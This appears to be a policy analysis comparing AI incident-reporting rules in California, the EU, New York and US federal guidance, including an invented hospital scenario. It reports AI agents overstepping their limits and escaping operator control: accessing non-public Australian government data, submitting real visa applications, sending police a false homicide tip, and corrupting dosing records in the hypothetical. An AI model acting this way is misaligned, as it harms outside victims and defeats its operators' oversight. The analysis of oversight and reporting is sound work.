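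Much of how this will work in practice is still undecided. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer was Scott Singer, lists how to sort and prioritise incident information among California's early choices in carrying out the law. It also concludes that the state will need to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Several contributors to the study have since changed jobs, including one who now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. They know the subject from the perspectives of both government and developers, but some now work for organisations with a stake in the state's decisions.

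### The European rules

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

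The Act requires the report "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. The reports should cover far more than California's short statement, including the chain of events, the people affected, the company's response and, eventually, the root cause.

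Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets and confidential business information they receive, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Authorities can still exchange information, issue warnings, and share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. A European official who learns of a dangerous flaw can therefore warn hospitals without publishing the developer's report.

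New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but sends incident reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. California's reports go to an agency that handles emergencies. Ziosi et al. count Illinois's bill, SB 315, among the state frameworks inspired by California's.

The table also includes the voluntary practices that three US federal agencies published in October 2026, because these practices cover many events that the laws do not.

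| Rule | What sets off a report | First deadline | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any of four critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | A yearly report with anonymised, combined information |
| European Union, AI Act and code | A serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
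| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report from that office |
| US federal practices | An agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's controls, or a near miss | None | The testing centre at NIST, and the NSA | Details from the developer, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

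### One incident under two laws

In this invented case, a developer sells a model that manages hospital computer networks. On 1 March, the model escapes its operator's control, breaks into medication software used in California and France, and corrupts some dosing records. One patient in each place is hurt. The hospitals restore their records from backups without learning what caused the damage. On 21 March, the developer discovers that its model was responsible and still has working passwords.

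| Date | California | European Union | What the public must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| 21 March | The deadlines start | The deadlines start | Nothing |
| 22 March | An appropriate authority, because the model could still change doses | No fixed deadline yet | Nothing |
| 26 March | No further deadline | AI Office receives the first report, on the cybersecurity breach | Nothing |
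| 5 April | Office of Emergency Services receives a report | Last day to report the patient's injury, if the first report did not cover it | Nothing |
| 23 April | Amendment optional | AI Office receives an update | Nothing |
| 30 April: the developer cancels the last password | Amendment optional | The 60 days for the final report start | Nothing |
| 29 June | Amendment optional | Last day for the final report | Nothing |
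| 1 January | Legislature and Governor receive the yearly report | No further deadline | Possibly an anonymised entry in California's report |

The French authorities get a fuller and earlier account, unless the Californian authority that received the urgent notice asks for more. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the developer to tell the hospitals, although other laws, such as those on breaches of personal data, might. Otherwise, the hospitals would have to rely on an official or the developer to warn them.

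If no patient had been hurt, California might not have received a report, even though the model did the same thing. A company that had signed the European code would still have to consider the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Under both sets of rules, the 20 days before the discovery don't count, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time after an incident to report it than one that finds the problem at once.

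### Washington's October

The federal government began building its own reporting process after Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had taken several unintended actions during tests. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays an Axios account in which the group called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The account mentioned no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for ignoring the demand.

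Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that at its first formal meeting, the group asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Involving the Pentagon makes sense for speed and secrecy, but Anthropic may hesitate to report its own failures frankly to a department it has fought in court.

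The next day, 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains their central term, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of its work or the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

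The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, its action counts as instructed. The distinction helps investigators tell a hijacked model from one that departs from its task. But a hospital with a damaged database needs help in either case, and a developer may not know the cause when it first has to decide whether to report.

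The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's testing centre and the NSA, and to still make any reports to CISA that the law requires. They also ask companies to preserve the model and its test environment as far as an investigation needs them. Preserving the model would have helped the outsiders who examined the Hugging Face breach but could not query the main model.

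California therefore imposes a stronger reporting duty than the federal government but defines incidents more narrowly. The federal rules could change soon. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering making reports mandatory, and that its head, Jay Clayton, described a timely, comprehensive reporting process as a priority. The group was created on 4 October and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send the president its recommendations.

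A federal rule could also reduce what developers report to California. The codified section on CounselStack, a legal research site, lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require sending anything to California. The October practices probably don't qualify, since they set no comparable deadline. If a later federal rule qualified, a developer could report only to the federal government, and the state's yearly summary might omit incidents it was meant to count.

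### A Medicare portal and 20 visa forms

In June 2026, according to California's complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that the affected systems included a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. He writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, which means late August or September.

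Anthropic's case involved a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government, and that the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

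On its face, Anthropic behaved better than OpenAI, and it did come forward soon after finding the problem. But *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, dates the discovery to late September, so the State Department must have waited longer to hear about the May application than Australia waited to hear about its portal. The two companies may have spent that time differently. Anthropic's delay came mostly from not noticing the problem. The 84-day figure for OpenAI does not separate the time it took to notice from the time it then waited, and only the wait after noticing would be a reporting failure.

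Another Anthropic incident followed the same pattern. On 18 July, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and told the police in early October. The police objected to the whole delay, including the time before Anthropic detected the tip. This is understandable, since a false lead wastes as much of a detective's time whether or not the company knows about it.

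A deadline that starts at discovery would have done little for Philadelphia or the State Department. To shorten the time before discovery, a rule would have to require developers to check their agents' outgoing traffic within a set period, such as a week after each test. These checks would cost money and produce false alarms, but without them a developer could meet a 24-hour deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

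None of the three incidents clearly meets SB 53's definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The law's list of officials who may receive reports also does not explicitly include an Australian agency or a Pennsylvania police department. The companies informed both directly. The public learned less at first, because Anthropic's published report did not name the systems involved.

Anthropic was rebuked even though it came forward. RMF24 reports that Clayton demanded immediate and full transparency towards everyone concerned and the public, and that the White House group warned it would not tolerate late reports. Other companies might respond by reporting faster, or by looking less hard for old incidents.

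### Whether secrecy brings fuller reports

Hoefer describes the trade-off in candid reporting. A candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Those details help prevent the next incident, but they would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. If a company expects its report to be used against it in a lawsuit, its lawyers will probably write a shorter one.

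Aviation offers the best-known evidence that confidentiality can help. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way.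 NASA has since received more than two million reports.

The large number of reports is good evidence that people will describe their own errors when they feel safe. Pilots get both confidentiality and protection against penalties, so the number can't be used to separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't measure how often any kind of error happens, because people choose whether to report. Individual reports may still be incomplete.

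The arrangement also differs from California's in almost every way that might encourage candour. NASA cannot punish anyone, whereas California's Attorney General can see a developer's report and sue the company. A pilot fears losing a licence, but a developer has lawyers, investors and a share price to consider. SB 53 offers no equivalent of the FAA's immunity from some penalties. NASA also publishes many reports with identifying details removed, so any pilot or researcher can read what went wrong. California keeps the text of its reports secret and plans to publish combined information.

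Aviation is therefore a much better precedent for hiding who reported a near miss than for hiding what happened. Serious accidents fall under different rules. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them and publishes its findings, and a company cannot keep a crash secret by reporting it in confidence.

California's own experts suggested in a 2025 report that the state could create a public registry of AI incidents, similar to systems in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. The Legislature instead exempted incident reports from public-records law, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a working password or an attack method, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a monitor failed a year earlier.

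A closer model for companies is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for airlines. An airline that promptly reports its own violation before the FAA finds it, and then fixes the cause, can avoid a civil penalty. An AI version could reward a developer for finding its own near misses without protecting one that hid a serious breach. The protection would have to depend on the quality of the report, because otherwise a developer could get it by filing one vague paragraph.

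### What victims, researchers and courts lose

Victims have the least to gain from confidentiality. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He objects that the federal practices are written for companies that train or test agents, and that none of the victims was such a company when the agents reached them. His company sells security services to potential victims, but he is right about the agencies' stated audience. He advises organisations to keep logs that an agent can't alter and to check the agent's own account, though the logs help only if an organisation knows it should look at them.

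Researchers need less identifying information than victims do, but more technical detail than California's yearly report is likely to contain. To find out which controls fail repeatedly, they would need to know what the agent was doing, which control it got past and how someone noticed. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study what information people need to share about AI incidents, including technical evidence and context. A common format would let an office publish useful descriptions without the developer's name, although the best-known incidents would still be easy to recognise.

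Courts can get much more, because a judge can order a company to produce records and can seal sensitive ones. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July breach and other incidents. He claims that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about safety, and that its testing created a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major developer has found.

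The suit is partly a dispute about access to information. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI during its investigation. The office complains that OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents, so nobody knows the full scope of the problem (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company failed to provide details on dozens of other incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and would continue to share information.

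OpenAI itself disclosed most of the known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a statement in which Bonta calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", though not all 80 are confirmed cyberattacks.

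California's complaint is that OpenAI gave the number without the details, though company lawyers will see a warning about candour, since a number that OpenAI supplied became a headline against it. If OpenAI had been able to keep both the number and the details confidential and unusable in court, California would have had little means of checking whether the company's public promises about safety were true. Other states have no right to see California's files, and Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition demanding answers directly, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

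California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, although the court could count them differently. The orders Bonta wants could cost far more, because they would make OpenAI change how it tests models and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

American aviation law has a compromise for this conflict. In a lawsuit for damages, neither side can use the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but both can use the facts its investigators recorded. People can therefore help the board work out what went wrong without its conclusions being used to decide who pays, and victims still get the evidence. SB 53 instead treats facts and conclusions alike. It exempts the whole incident report from public-records requests but does not shield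 any of it from a subpoena.
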